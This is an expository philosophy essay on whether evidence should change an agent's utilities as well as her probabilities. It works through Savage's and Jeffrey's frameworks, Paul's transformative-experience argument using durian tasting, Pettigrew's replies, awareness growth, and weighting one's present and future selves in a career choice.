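# Should Evidence Change What We Want? Arguments for Revising Utilities as Well as Probabilities

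## Beliefs, desires and the standard rule for responding to evidence

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together, and what she should choose given both. It usually represents her beliefs with a probability function and her desires with a utility function. Under the standard rule, she revises her probabilities when she learns something new but keeps her utilities the same. The rationale is that her utilities represent how she would like the world to be, while evidence is about how it actually is.

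Some philosophers doubt that the rule is right in every case. Someone who tastes an unfamiliar fruit gets a kind of evidence, and so does someone who learns that people in her position usually come to want different things within a few years. It may seem that what they value should change as well as their beliefs. Others reply that, when such cases are described carefully, only beliefs change. The dispute depends on what exactly the standard rule keeps fixed, which is not obvious, because much of what people ordinarily call "wanting" shifts with every piece of news.

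### Probability, utility and expected utility

A probability function assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1, called a credence, for how strongly the agent believes it. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, her credences in them must sum to 1. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome for how much she values it, where an outcome is a description full enough to settle everything she cares about. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever motivates the agent, including moral commitments and bodily cravings, so it is not the same as pleasure or self-interest.

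The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. In the table below, the rows are her possible acts, the middle columns are the states of the world she is unsure about, and each cell holds an outcome with an illustrative utility.

| | Rain (probability 0.2) | No rain (probability 0.8) | Expected utility |
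|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | Miserable wet stroll: 0 | Very comfortable stroll: 10 | 8 |
| Take the umbrella | Comfortable stroll: 7 | Comfortable stroll: 7 | 7 |

The last column shows the expected utility of each act, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Under standard theory, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

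The 7 means that she would be indifferent between a comfortable stroll for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the very comfortable one and a 30% chance of the wet one, so it gives more information than a ranking would. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives new numbers that represent the same desires. A change in the numbers therefore reflects a change in what she values only if it alters the order of the outcomes or the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

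### Conditionalization

Now suppose she looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. The standard rule for her credences is conditionalization: on learning E, and nothing beyond E, she adopts her old probabilities given E as her new ones. For any proposition X,

P_new(X) = P_old(X given E) = P_old(X and E) / P_old(E).

To apply the rule, she also needs likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each state. Say she thinks dark clouds are 80% likely if it is going to rain and 30% likely if it is not. Before she saw the clouds, her credence in clouds with rain was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and her credence in clouds without rain was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which makes 0.40 for clouds overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update into simple steps. She first drops to zero her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, here the ones with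 a clear sky. She then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The factor is 2.5, so her credence in rain becomes 0.4 and her credence in no rain becomes 0.6. The scaling preserves the ratio between the two remaining possibilities because both include dark clouds, so the evidence gives her no further reason to favor either.

The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is now 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 7 for taking it, so she takes it. Her preference between the acts has reversed, although none of the utilities in the table has changed.

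Conditionalization links an agent's credences at one time to her credences at a later time, unlike the requirement that credences sum to 1, which applies at a single time. The other half of the standard rule, that her utility function stays the same, also links two times. Decision theorists usually treat it as a background assumption, and it does not follow from the axioms that govern preferences at a single moment.

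### Savage and Jeffrey

How cleanly one can separate the two halves depends on which version of decision theory one uses. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), kept beliefs and desires apart from the start. States are the objects of belief and outcomes are the objects of desire. An act f is a function that assigns an outcome f(s) to every state s, and its expected utility is

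U(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) × P(sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the states. There are two measures of value in this formula, the utility u for outcomes and the expected utility U for acts, and only U depends on probabilities. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, then they fix a single probability function, together with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

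One of those axioms, State Neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whichever state she supposes to be actual. If she satisfies it and sticks to the preferences she already has on each supposition, learning about the states will never change how she ranks the outcomes.

Whether State Neutrality is reasonable depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the value of "I drink lemonade this weekend" depends on the weather, which violates the axiom. Savage's theory therefore requires a more specific outcome, "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But his proof also requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns lemonade in hot weather to a state in which the weather is cold. It is hard to see how, or why, anyone should have a preference about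 that.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, took another route in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, propositions are the objects of belief and desire alike, and acts are simply propositions that the agent can make true. A single function, desirability, measures how welcome the news would be that a proposition is true. If p₁, …, pₙ are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true, which between them cover every way, then

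Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p).

Jeffrey's formula gives leaving the umbrella the same value as before, 8, provided that leaving it doesn't change the probability of rain. Unlike Savage's theory, it also gives a value to rain itself. Suppose the walker, before looking outside, thinks there is a 25% chance that she will take the umbrella, whatever the weather. Then the desirability of rain is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.75, and the desirability of no rain is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.25. If she became more confident that she would take the umbrella, rain would be less bad news, even though she would value each kind of stroll the same as before.

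So desirability mixes belief with value, and the mixture is thorough enough that one can work backwards from it. Write T for a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". Its desirability is 0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8 × 9.25 = 7.75. Rearranging Jeffrey's formula gives

P(rain) = (Des(T) − Des(no rain)) / (Des(rain) − Des(no rain)),

which is (7.75 − 9.25) / (1.75 − 9.25), or 0.2, the credence she started with. If one has only her ranking of propositions and not the numbers, the separation is harder. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out conditions under which a desirability function and a probability function jointly represent a ranking. Unless the agent's preferences are unbounded, however, more than one such pair may do so, and the rival probability functions can disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. In Jeffrey's framework, then, an agent's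 preferences do not always settle how much of her attitude is belief and how much is desire.

### What a lottery ticket shows

Suppose an agent can have one of two tickets in a lottery with a thousand tickets and a single prize. Winning has a utility of 1,000 for her and losing has a utility of 0, so each ticket has an expected utility of 1 and she does not care which she gets. Then she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner. Its expected utility rises to 1,000, the other's falls to 0, and she now wants the left-hand ticket much more than the other.

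In one perfectly good sense the news has changed what she wants. In another it has not, since she wanted the prize all along and merely found out which piece of paper would get it for her. In Jeffrey's terms, the desirability of "I take the left-hand ticket" has risen from 1 to 1,000, while that of "I take the left-hand ticket and it wins" was 1,000 before and is 1,000 still. The pattern is general. If an agent conditionalizes on E and keeps her utilities for fully described outcomes, then for any proposition A compatible with E,

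Des_new(A) = Des_old(A and E).

The reason is that Des(A) averages over the ways for A to be true, and conditionalization removes those in which E is false without touching the values or the relative weights of the rest. (The conditional desirability that figures in some proposed rules for updating desires is a close relative of this quantity.)

The agent's preference for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference, because it depends on her preference for winning over losing and on a belief about the ticket. A fundamental preference does not depend on further preferences and beliefs. A wish for a headache to stop is usually fundamental, since the sufferer would want it gone even if she had no further reason. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, use this distinction to describe the standard view. On that view, an agent never changes her fundamental preferences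 over fully specified outcomes. At most, she changes her derived preferences over actions when she learns more about their likely outcomes.

The qualification "fully specified" matters, as a case adapted from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. An agent ultimately cares about two things, being free of pain and being admired. She gives utility 5 to being admired without pain, 1 to being admired and in pain, 0 to having neither pain nor admiration, and −5 to being in pain and not admired. If she is 90% confident that people would admire her for suffering, the desirability of pain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If she is only 10% confident, it is −4.4. So even her attitude to pain, which seems as basic as an attitude could be, changes with her beliefs, while the four utilities stay the same. Schwarz calls these four utilities her intrinsic utility function and points out that any such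 function is compatible with any credences. In a blog post, *A note on the scaling of desirability*, he suggests the same method for Jeffrey's theory, factoring out the influence of belief by looking at the desirabilities of maximally specific propositions.

Utility revision, in the strict sense, is a change in that list in response to evidence. A change in the expected utility of an act does not count, and neither does a change in the desirability of a proposition that leaves open something the agent cares about. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every utility does not count either, because the gaps between outcomes stay the same. Agents make this kind of adjustment after good or bad news if they follow the convention, used by some writers, of setting the desirability of T at 0.

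The words "in response to evidence" also exclude many changes in preference. People's fundamental preferences do seem to change, and Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give the examples of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after becoming friends with a neighbour. They find it unsatisfactory to explain such changes by information alone, and they model them as changes in which features of the alternatives motivate the agent. A feature can also stop motivating someone. For example, a poor person who grows rich may stop caring about what matters to the poor while remembering every fact about poverty.

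These examples cast doubt on the idea that fundamental preferences never change, but they do not show that evidence ever makes it rational to change them. The crash may have turned the businessman towards charity without giving him any reason to change, as a knock on the head might have done. An argument for revising utilities needs a case in which the evidence justifies the new utilities, roughly as the clouds justify more confidence in rain.

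The traditional argument that there are no such cases comes from David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, an agent can coherently keep her ultimate aims whatever she learns about the facts. If Hume is right, coherence never requires her to revise her utilities in response to evidence. But revising them need not be a mistake, and coherence need not be the only standard for judging whether to do so.

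### Three claims about revising desires

Philosophers who argue against the standard rule differ in what they reject. The most modest claim is that some evidence should change utilities. The usual candidates are learning what an experience is like and learning that one's preferences will change. A defender of this claim can accept the standard rule for evidence about clouds, lottery tickets and nearly everything else.

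Another claim is that any evidence could be represented by a change in utilities instead of probabilities. Olav Vassend, in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* (2021), observes that nothing in the formal theory rules this out. The claim is startling because it applies to the clouds as much as to the unfamiliar fruit, but as it stands it concerns only what an agent could do.

The most ambitious claim is that there is a general norm for updating desires whenever evidence comes in, as conditionalization is for beliefs. Richard Bradley's *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) shows that there are intermediate positions between this claim and the standard rule. Becker's thesis, named after the economist Gary Becker, is that one can explain behaviour in general as the maximization of expected utility with fixed and universal tastes. Bradley's classical conditioning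 model explains every change of preference by new information. His Jeffrey conditioning model also allows for changes in the agent's prior beliefs. Both models hold her fundamental desires fixed, and only his generalized conditioning model allows them to change.

An argument for one of these claims need not support the others. If tasting a fruit should change the utility of eating it, the reason may be that one learns something from tasting that one could not have learned in any other way. This isn't true of a weather report, so the argument doesn't support a norm that covers weather reports. Similarly, suppose the walker could leave her credence in rain at 0.2, adjust her utilities to take account of the clouds, and still take the umbrella. That would show that changing utilities can lead to the same act as changing credences, but not that the clouds have made a dry stroll any less valuable.

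A general norm for desires need not revise utilities. The formula Des_new(A) = Des_old(A and E) is a general rule for updating desires in Jeffrey's sense, and an agent who follows it never changes the utility of any fully described outcome.

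## Learning what an experience is like

One convincing example would be enough to show that some evidence should change utilities. The candidate that philosophers have discussed most comes from L. A. Paul's *Transformative experience* (2014). Paul argued that people facing a dramatically new experience can know very little about what it will be like for them, even though they try to imagine this when deciding whether to have it. Most of her examples are major life events, such as becoming a parent or going to war. The simplest is tasting a durian for the first time.

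Durian is a tropical fruit with a notorious smell. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats two of the reports that Paul quotes, that it "smells like dead rats" and that people "either love or despise" it. In Paul's view, such reports do not convey the taste or let a listener tell how she would value it. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she could have learned this only by having it.

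Paul's own concern is rational choice. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, concluded that a choice to have a child is not rational if it rests on projections of what having one would be like, and that the same goes for a choice to remain childless. A claim about revising utilities needs one more step. Applied to a diner who has never eaten durian, the whole argument runs:

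1. How much eating durian is worth to her depends on what it is like for her to eat it.
2. She cannot know what it is like until she has eaten it.
3. So she cannot assign a utility to eating it beforehand.
4. Once she has eaten it, she can. So the experience has supplied a utility that she lacked, or changed a provisional one.

"Cannot assign a utility" could mean two things. The diner may already have a utility for eating durian but be unable to find out what it is without tasting it. Tasting would then inform her about an attitude she already had, and the standard rule would still hold. Or she may not have such a utility yet. Paul takes this second view in a reply quoted in *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate. Paul writes that the agent "lacks psychologically real, rationally assignable utilities" for the outcomes in question because she cannot represent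 them in the necessary way.

Even that would not quite be a change of utility. An agent who acquires a utility where she had none hasn't abandoned an old one, just as someone who forms her first opinion on a subject hasn't changed her mind. In such a case the standard rule would be incomplete, which is less serious than being wrong.

### What makes the fruit valuable

Paul uses "subjective value" to mean the part of an outcome's value that comes from what it is like to live through it. She grants that outcomes also have other kinds of value, such as moral value, but argues that the subjective part might turn out to be so good or so bad that it outweighs all the other value the agent knows about.

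Much of the criticism concerns parenthood. As Villiger describes it, *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (Bykvist and Stefánsson, 2017) replies that this worry troubles only a "texture fetishist", someone for whom an outcome's value depends very largely on how it feels. They say other people can decide based on what they know about the non-experiential side of having children. Villiger defends Paul and holds that what a person doesn't know about the outcome can always outweigh what they do know.

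The durian example avoids most of this dispute. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, agrees with Paul about new tastes in a safe setting, where nothing else is at stake and it is sensible to care only about how the fruit tastes. He objects when she extends the treatment to joining a war or having a child. Trying the fruit is also a simpler case than becoming a parent, which may change a person's core preferences and so raise a separate problem.

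Bykvist considers two ways in which an experience's value might "depend on what it is like", and finds problems with both. Suppose the value lies in the diner's response, so that durian is worth a lot to her if she likes it a lot. Then she can know the value without knowing the taste, as long as she knows that she will like it. Suppose instead that features of the taste add value in their own right, as Paul implies when she ties the value partly to the intensity of the experience. Bykvist answers that not even wine connoisseurs think a wine improves whenever its acidity, sweetness or tannins become more intense, because balance matters most. For a piece of fruit, it is much more natural to think that value depends on liking. That view also helps the critics, because people often have evidence about what they will like without any idea of how it will taste.

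### What she can know before tasting

The idea that some knowledge requires experience owes a good deal to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has read everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red. In *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, Friedman (2015) distinguishes the exact phenomenal information that only the experience can give from the partial information that people nearly always have from similar experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of someone who knows green and red grapes. Unlike Mary, this person can form a fair idea of an unfamiliar yellow one.

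Paul accepts that some new experiences are of this kind. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which Paul co-authored, contrasts seeing red for the first time with drinking an avocado-raspberry milkshake. Someone who knows avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can combine that knowledge to work out roughly what the drink is like, but no combination of other colours yields red.

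They also offer a way to measure the difference. In a simulation inspired by the novel *Flatland*, an agent learned to navigate a two-dimensional world and then moved to either a larger two-dimensional world or a three-dimensional one. The agent could build on its earlier learning in the larger flat world, but in three dimensions that learning helped so little that the agent was almost starting from scratch. The researchers propose this as the mark of an epistemically transformative change, which comes in degrees. The simulation supports the premise that old knowledge sometimes doesn't carry over to new experience. It provides less evidence about value, because the researchers specify in advance what counts as a reward, so the agent never has to find out how much it likes anything.

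When critics point out that new experiences resemble old ones, Paul can answer that an experience does not transform someone who already knows enough about what it is like. Whether an experience is transformative then depends on who has it. Tasting durian, for example, may not be transformative for someone who has eaten many soft and pungent fruits. This reply defends the premise by limiting it to fewer cases.

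Villiger reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) that found people predict their emotional reactions to transformative outcomes no less accurately than their reactions to familiar ones. If the value of an experience depends on how much people like it, their ability to predict that reaction matters more than their ability to imagine the taste.

### From an unknown taste to an unknown utility

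The weak point is the step from "she doesn't know what it is like" to "she can't assign it a utility". Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that one can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience. In one of their cases, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a positive experience that nobody can describe. A person who hears this has a good reason to look into the box, even though she has no idea what doing so is like.

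The durian differs from the box because reports about the durian conflict. But conflicting reports are a reason for middling credences, which expected utility theory can handle. Friedman makes a similar point using the example of a shark attack. Paul allows that someone who has never been in a shark's jaws can rationally prefer to stay out of them. This person could conceivably find a mauling ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. Friedman asks why similarly remote possibilities should stop anyone from forming a rational preference about having children or trying new foods.

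A further difficulty is that many decision theorists do not think agents consult their utilities. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, calls their view the preference-first conception. On this view, an agent's credences and utilities are simply numbers that represent her preferences. If the diner prefers pineapple to durian and durian to a mouthful of soap, and has similarly definite preferences among gambles on these, then she has a utility for eating durian, however little she knows about the taste. Paul's argument applies only to what Pettigrew calls the deliberative conception, where an agent uses her credences and utilities to arrive at her preferences or to justify them. Friedman concludes that decision theory itself does not make such choices irrational, and that they are irrational because of Paul's further demand that rational preferences rest on a sufficiently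 rich act of imagination.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew accepts the deliberative conception and shows how an agent can deliberate anyway. His example is Vegemite, a salty yeast spread that he has never tried. His method is to treat ignorance about one's utilities as ignorance about the world. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the utility functions that the agent might have. Each state S splits into several finer states of the form "S, and my utility function is uᵢ", and the utility of an act A in one of these is

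u(A and S and my utility function is uᵢ) = uᵢ(A and S).

This is an instance of fine-graining, which means describing states or outcomes in more detail so that an apparent change of utility becomes a change of belief about which state or outcome is actual. Suppose the diner can have a slice of pineapple, which she already knows and values at 3, or a slice of durian. From what she has heard, she thinks there is a 0.4 probability that durian is worth 10 to her and a 0.6 probability that it is worth −5.

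| | Durian is worth 10 to her (probability 0.4) | Durian is worth −5 to her (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat durian | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Eat pineapple | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Eating durian has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, so she should take the pineapple. She has compared the two options without knowing what durian tastes like.

In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew explains why putting the possible tastes into the states instead of the utilities would not always work, though it may seem more natural. Someone who enters a room where she will either gain £5 or lose £5 can list both possibilities and knows how much she values each. But nobody can be sure of having listed every taste that Vegemite might have, and some may be so unfamiliar that their value is unknown too. The possible utilities, however,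 are just numbers, and common sense limits their range. Whatever Vegemite tastes like, eating it will be better than severe pain and worse than seeing a loved one happy.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and in most cases other people's reports are the obvious source. Suppose a friend who knows the diner's tastes recommends durian. The diner thinks he would do so with probability 0.9 if it were worth 10 to her, and with probability 0.3 if it were worth −5, since he is an enthusiast. By conditionalization, her credence that it is worth 10 becomes

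(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 2/3.

The expected utility of durian rises from 1 to 5, and she should now order it. Her friend's unreliability weakens the effect of his advice but doesn't cancel it. Pettigrew applies the same analysis to the testimony of parents, who may feel pressure to say that parenthood is wonderful whether or not they find it so.

A person also has to decide whose reports are relevant, since people who have eaten Vegemite since childhood are a poor guide for a newcomer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone unsure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. Moss's argument counts against a claim to knowledge, but calculating expected utility requires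 only credences. Pettigrew compares such a person to a doctor who must decide whether to prescribe a drug when she has its success rates for several groups of patients but isn't sure which group her own patient most resembles.

Without any reports, the diner's probabilities would be more arbitrary. Suppose she knows only that her utility for a food is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, and she gives each a probability of 1/5. A critic could object that fifteen different tastes might correspond to −50 and only one to −100. Pettigrew concedes this but replies that spreading probability evenly over possibilities always depends on how one divides them, whether they concern utilities or the colour of a handkerchief in someone's pocket.

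Several other philosophers agree that evidence can be enough without tasting. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa add that a new experience's partial resemblance to familiar ones can support credences about how desirable it would be. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome will be like are enough to make a rational decision in the ordinary way.

Paul's main answer is that such choices may be rational but are not authentic, because someone who decides from statistics about other people does not choose from her own point of view. Pettigrew disagrees. If 70% of survey respondents assign a high utility to being a parent, a reader may adopt a credence of 0.7 that she will too. But she would reasonably abandon that credence if she learned that the respondents' values differ drastically from hers in every other sphere. So she was using the survey to learn about herself,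 not deferring to the majority. The dispute continues, and Pereira (2025), in *Transformative Experiences*, builds an introduction to the subject around whether such choices can be both rational and true to one's own values. Villiger notes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory definition of authentic choice. Any such definition would concern how a person should decide before the experience, so it would not settle whether the first bite of durian changes a utility.

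Randell (2023) also objects, in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, that measuring utilities by the gambles an agent would accept fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Climbing a mountain without the danger would be a different experience and might be worth less to a mountaineer. Randell thinks that becoming a teacher or a parent involves risk in a similar way. If so, Pettigrew's method is less reliable for major life choices than for choices about fruit, where risk adds little to the value of the experience.

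### Two descriptions of one mouthful

Paul's own explanation for ordering the durian is that the diner may want to discover what it is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Paul calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value. If satisfying her curiosity is worth 2.5 to the diner, the durian's total value is 3.5, which is higher than the pineapple's. Bykvist thinks curiosity is a sensible reason to try a fruit but a frivolous reason to have a child. Once the diner has tasted durian, she no longer gets this extra value from it, but her utilities needn't have changed, because a first taste and a fifth are different outcomes.

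Setting aside her curiosity and the friend's advice, suppose the waiter brings durian by mistake. She tries it and finds it delicious. We can describe what happened in two ways.

| | Before the taste | After the taste | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief changes | Probability 0.4 that durian is worth 10 to her | Probability 1 that it is worth 10 to her | The utilities 10, −5 and 3 |
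| A utility changes | Eating durian has utility 1 | Eating durian has utility 10 | Her probabilities about the world |

On both descriptions, she prefers pineapple before the taste and durian after it, so her choices between the two fruits cannot show which description is correct.

Her attitude to a free sample is more revealing. Suppose that before she orders, the waiter offers her a morsel too small to matter in itself but large enough to show her whether she likes durian. If she regards the taste as information, she expects to order durian with probability 0.4, getting 10, and pineapple with probability 0.6, getting 3. Her expected utility is then 5.8, which is 2.8 more than she would get by ordering pineapple straight away. But if she really does value durian at 1 and regards the sample as something that may alter her values, it has a 0.4 probability of making her order a dish that is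 worth only 1 by her current values. Her expected utility from taking the sample is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, which is less than 3, so she has a reason to refuse it, though hardly anyone thinks about free samples that way.

A defender of utility revision can reply that the diner should defer to the utility she will have after tasting, because she will then be better placed to judge. This seems right, but deferring means treating her later utility as the answer to a question she already had, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two possible answers. In that case, her earlier utility of 1 was an estimate, which she replaced with a better one after tasting.

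The definition of utility revision supports the same conclusion, because "I eat durian" is not a fully described outcome. It leaves open whether she enjoys the fruit, which is what she cares about most. The value of 1 she first gave to eating durian was a desirability in Jeffrey's sense, and it rose to 10 just as the desirability of the winning lottery ticket rose. Her friend's recommendation had already raised it from 1 to 5 before she tasted anything, and nobody would call that a change in her ultimate values. Anyone who says that the taste did change them needs to explain what it contributes besides stronger evidence of the same kind.

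One suggestion is that tasting the durian justifies her new preference in a way that hearsay could not. Friedman shows how much of Paul's argument depends on the idea that rational preferences must be based on information. If a person prefers one of two ice creams called Abracadabra and Zoolander without knowing what is in either, something seems wrong with her preference. Hume would deny that it was contrary to reason, and many decision theorists would ask only that her preferences be consistent with one another. But even if Paul is right that preferences need a basis in evidence, the person can acquire an informed preference by learning that one flavour is mint chocolate chip and the other is Oreo. This changes her beliefs about what is in the tubs, but not how much she likes mint or Oreos. So evidence can justify a new preference without changing any utility in the strict sense, and the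 same may be true when she tastes the durian.

### Tastes she could not have conceived of

The durian case differs from the ice cream case because the diner could not have thought of the taste in advance, if durian really is unlike anything she has eaten. The ice-cream buyer could have thought of mint chocolate chip and said how much she would like it. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, argue that Paul's cases are best understood as being like the diner's. The agent does not know what the possible outcomes are, let alone which one will occur, and she expects her awareness of them to grow.

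Awareness can grow by expansion, when someone recognises a further value that a familiar variable might take. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had never considered, in which she can still function reasonably well. Awareness can also grow by refinement, when she recognises a new variable, such as how sociable her child is and how much this affects her enjoyment of company. Steele and Stefánsson defend their account mainly by ruling out alternatives. Uncertainty about which outcome will occur is ordinary in decision theory, and even being unable to give precise probabilities seems too mild to explain what is special about seeing red for the first time.

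They do not conclude that rational choice is impossible. An agent can include a "catch-all" among the possibilities, meaning something that she cannot yet specify, and she can give it a value by asking how someone just like her but more aware would judge it. Write v for her present values and v⁺ for the values she might have once her awareness has grown. For an act f and an event E, which may be the catch-all, their principle of Awareness Reflection requires

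v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E)).

In words, on the supposition that her more aware self will value the outcome at a certain level, she should value it at that level now. If she expects no other personal change, does not care which of these values she ends up with, and expects her probabilities for the events to stay the same, it follows that

v(f(E)) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(f(E)).

Suppose the diner is certain that durian tastes like nothing she can describe, so the catch-all has a probability of 1. She gives a probability of 0.4 to valuing it at 10 and 0.6 to valuing it at −5. Her present value for eating durian is therefore 1, as it was on Pettigrew's method. When she tastes it and finds it delicious, the probability of the catch-all stays at 1, but the value of eating durian rises to 10 and the probability that 10 is her better-informed value rises from 0.4 to 1. Both descriptions in the table are therefore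 true of her.

Whether this counts as utility revision depends on what a "fully described outcome" is. Before the experience, the fullest description she had was "I eat durian and it has some taste I cannot describe." If that counts as full, its utility has changed in response to evidence, and the modest claim is true. If a full description must mention the actual taste, she previously had no attitude to that outcome, and the experience gave her a new utility rather than changing an existing one. The definition does not settle the matter, because it presupposes a fixed stock of descriptions, and awareness growth changes that stock.

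Conditionalization relies on the same assumption. It updates old credences, and the diner had none in any proposition about this taste. Pettigrew's method partly avoids the difficulty, because the diner could consider the proposition "durian is worth 10 to me" before tasting the fruit and can conditionalize on it afterward. That is enough for choosing between durian and pineapple. But conditionalization applies to everything she has learned, which includes what durian is like as well as how much she values it. The case therefore raises a difficulty for the rule for beliefs as well as the rule for utilities, and it would be odd to cite it as proof that desires should respond to evidence in a way that beliefs do not.

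Awareness Reflection requires deference to a later self only if that self is more aware and has not become less enlightened in some other way. It would not require a person to adopt in advance the cravings they would have after becoming addicted to a new drug. Steele and Stefánsson admit that, with these restrictions, the principle may rarely apply.

Awareness can also grow in ways other than through experience. Bykvist mentions scientific and technological breakthroughs that a person cannot grasp in advance because she lacks the concepts to describe them, although she knows they could matter a great deal to what she wants. If growing awareness is what makes the durian a special case, then learning a new scientific concept could also give someone utilities she did not have before, while tasting a yellow grape would not if she already knew how green and red grapes taste.

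## Learning that one's preferences will change

The diner who tried durian learned whether she liked it, but what she wanted from a meal stayed the same. Other experiences change what a person wants. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, and becoming a parent is the usual example. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike given his current preferences. But he has seen some friends and colleagues come to value time with their child above time with their friends after becoming parents, and he thinks the same could happen to him.

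Such an experience need not teach anyone anything new. Preferences also change without any dramatic experience, through ageing or slow cultural change. In all these cases, a person may learn beforehand, from statistics or from watching other people, that her preferences will change. Anyone arguing for utility revision has to show that this forecast gives her a reason to change her utilities now, before the causes of the later change take effect.

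### Three ways to respond

Suppose a graduate is choosing between acting and the civil service. She learns that people like her care much more about security by the time they are forty, whichever job they take. By her present values, a life in acting is worth 8 and a life in the civil service is worth 4. These numbers already allow for how she expects to feel later, including any regret. By the values she will have at forty, the acting life is worth 2 and the civil service life is worth 10.

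She might keep her current utilities and treat the coming change as a fact about the world, like a forecast of actors' pay. She would then choose career A, by 8 to 4. She might instead give her later utilities some weight in the decision while still valuing the two careers as she does now, as she might consider a partner's wishes without sharing them. Or she might adopt her later utilities immediately, so that she already values career B more than career A. Only this third response is utility revision in the strict sense, because the evidence changes how much she values a fully described life.

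Many changes of taste don't require one to revise one's utilities. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end. He should ask for chocolate, and he can do so without changing his values, since on both days he wants the ice cream that he will enjoy when he eats it. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because the brother cared about enjoying his food, and liking broccoli would have helped him do that.

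The two careers are harder to treat in the same way. Pettigrew has two objections to the suggestion that the graduate has a single constant aim, which is to get at each moment whatever she values at that moment. First, a novelist may work for years on a book while knowing that she will stop caring about it once it is finished. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, but she is surely not irrational to write the book. Second, someone with this aim would accept any change of values, however drastic, that made her easier to satisfy, and it is doubtful that such a person really values anything she now claims to value. So if the graduate keeps her utilities, they should be the ones she actually has, and her older self will then live with a choice based on values she no longer holds.

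### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew thinks both extremes are mistaken. If only a person's present values count, she can never abandon them unless doing so happens to serve them. If she cares only about being satisfied at each moment, her present values get no special consideration. He proposes treating the decision as one that her different selves make as a group. In a later blog post, he writes that he should regard himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves".

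The method requires her to describe each possible state of the world in enough detail to include the utility function she has at every time in it. If u₁, …, uₙ are her utility functions at the various times in state S, the utility she should use in deciding on an act A is

U(A and S) = α₁ × u₁(A and S) + … + αₙ × uₙ(A and S),

where the weights α₁, …, αₙ are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. She then works out expected utilities in the usual way, using her present credences.

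Suppose the graduate gives her past selves no weight. Her present self gets weight w, and her self at forty gets the rest.

| | Worth by her present values | Worth by her values at forty | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career A | 8 | 2 | 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w |
| Career B | 4 | 10 | 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w |

Career A scores higher only if 2 + 6w is greater than 10 − 6w, so w must be greater than 2/3. If she counts the two selves equally, career B scores 7 and career A scores 5.

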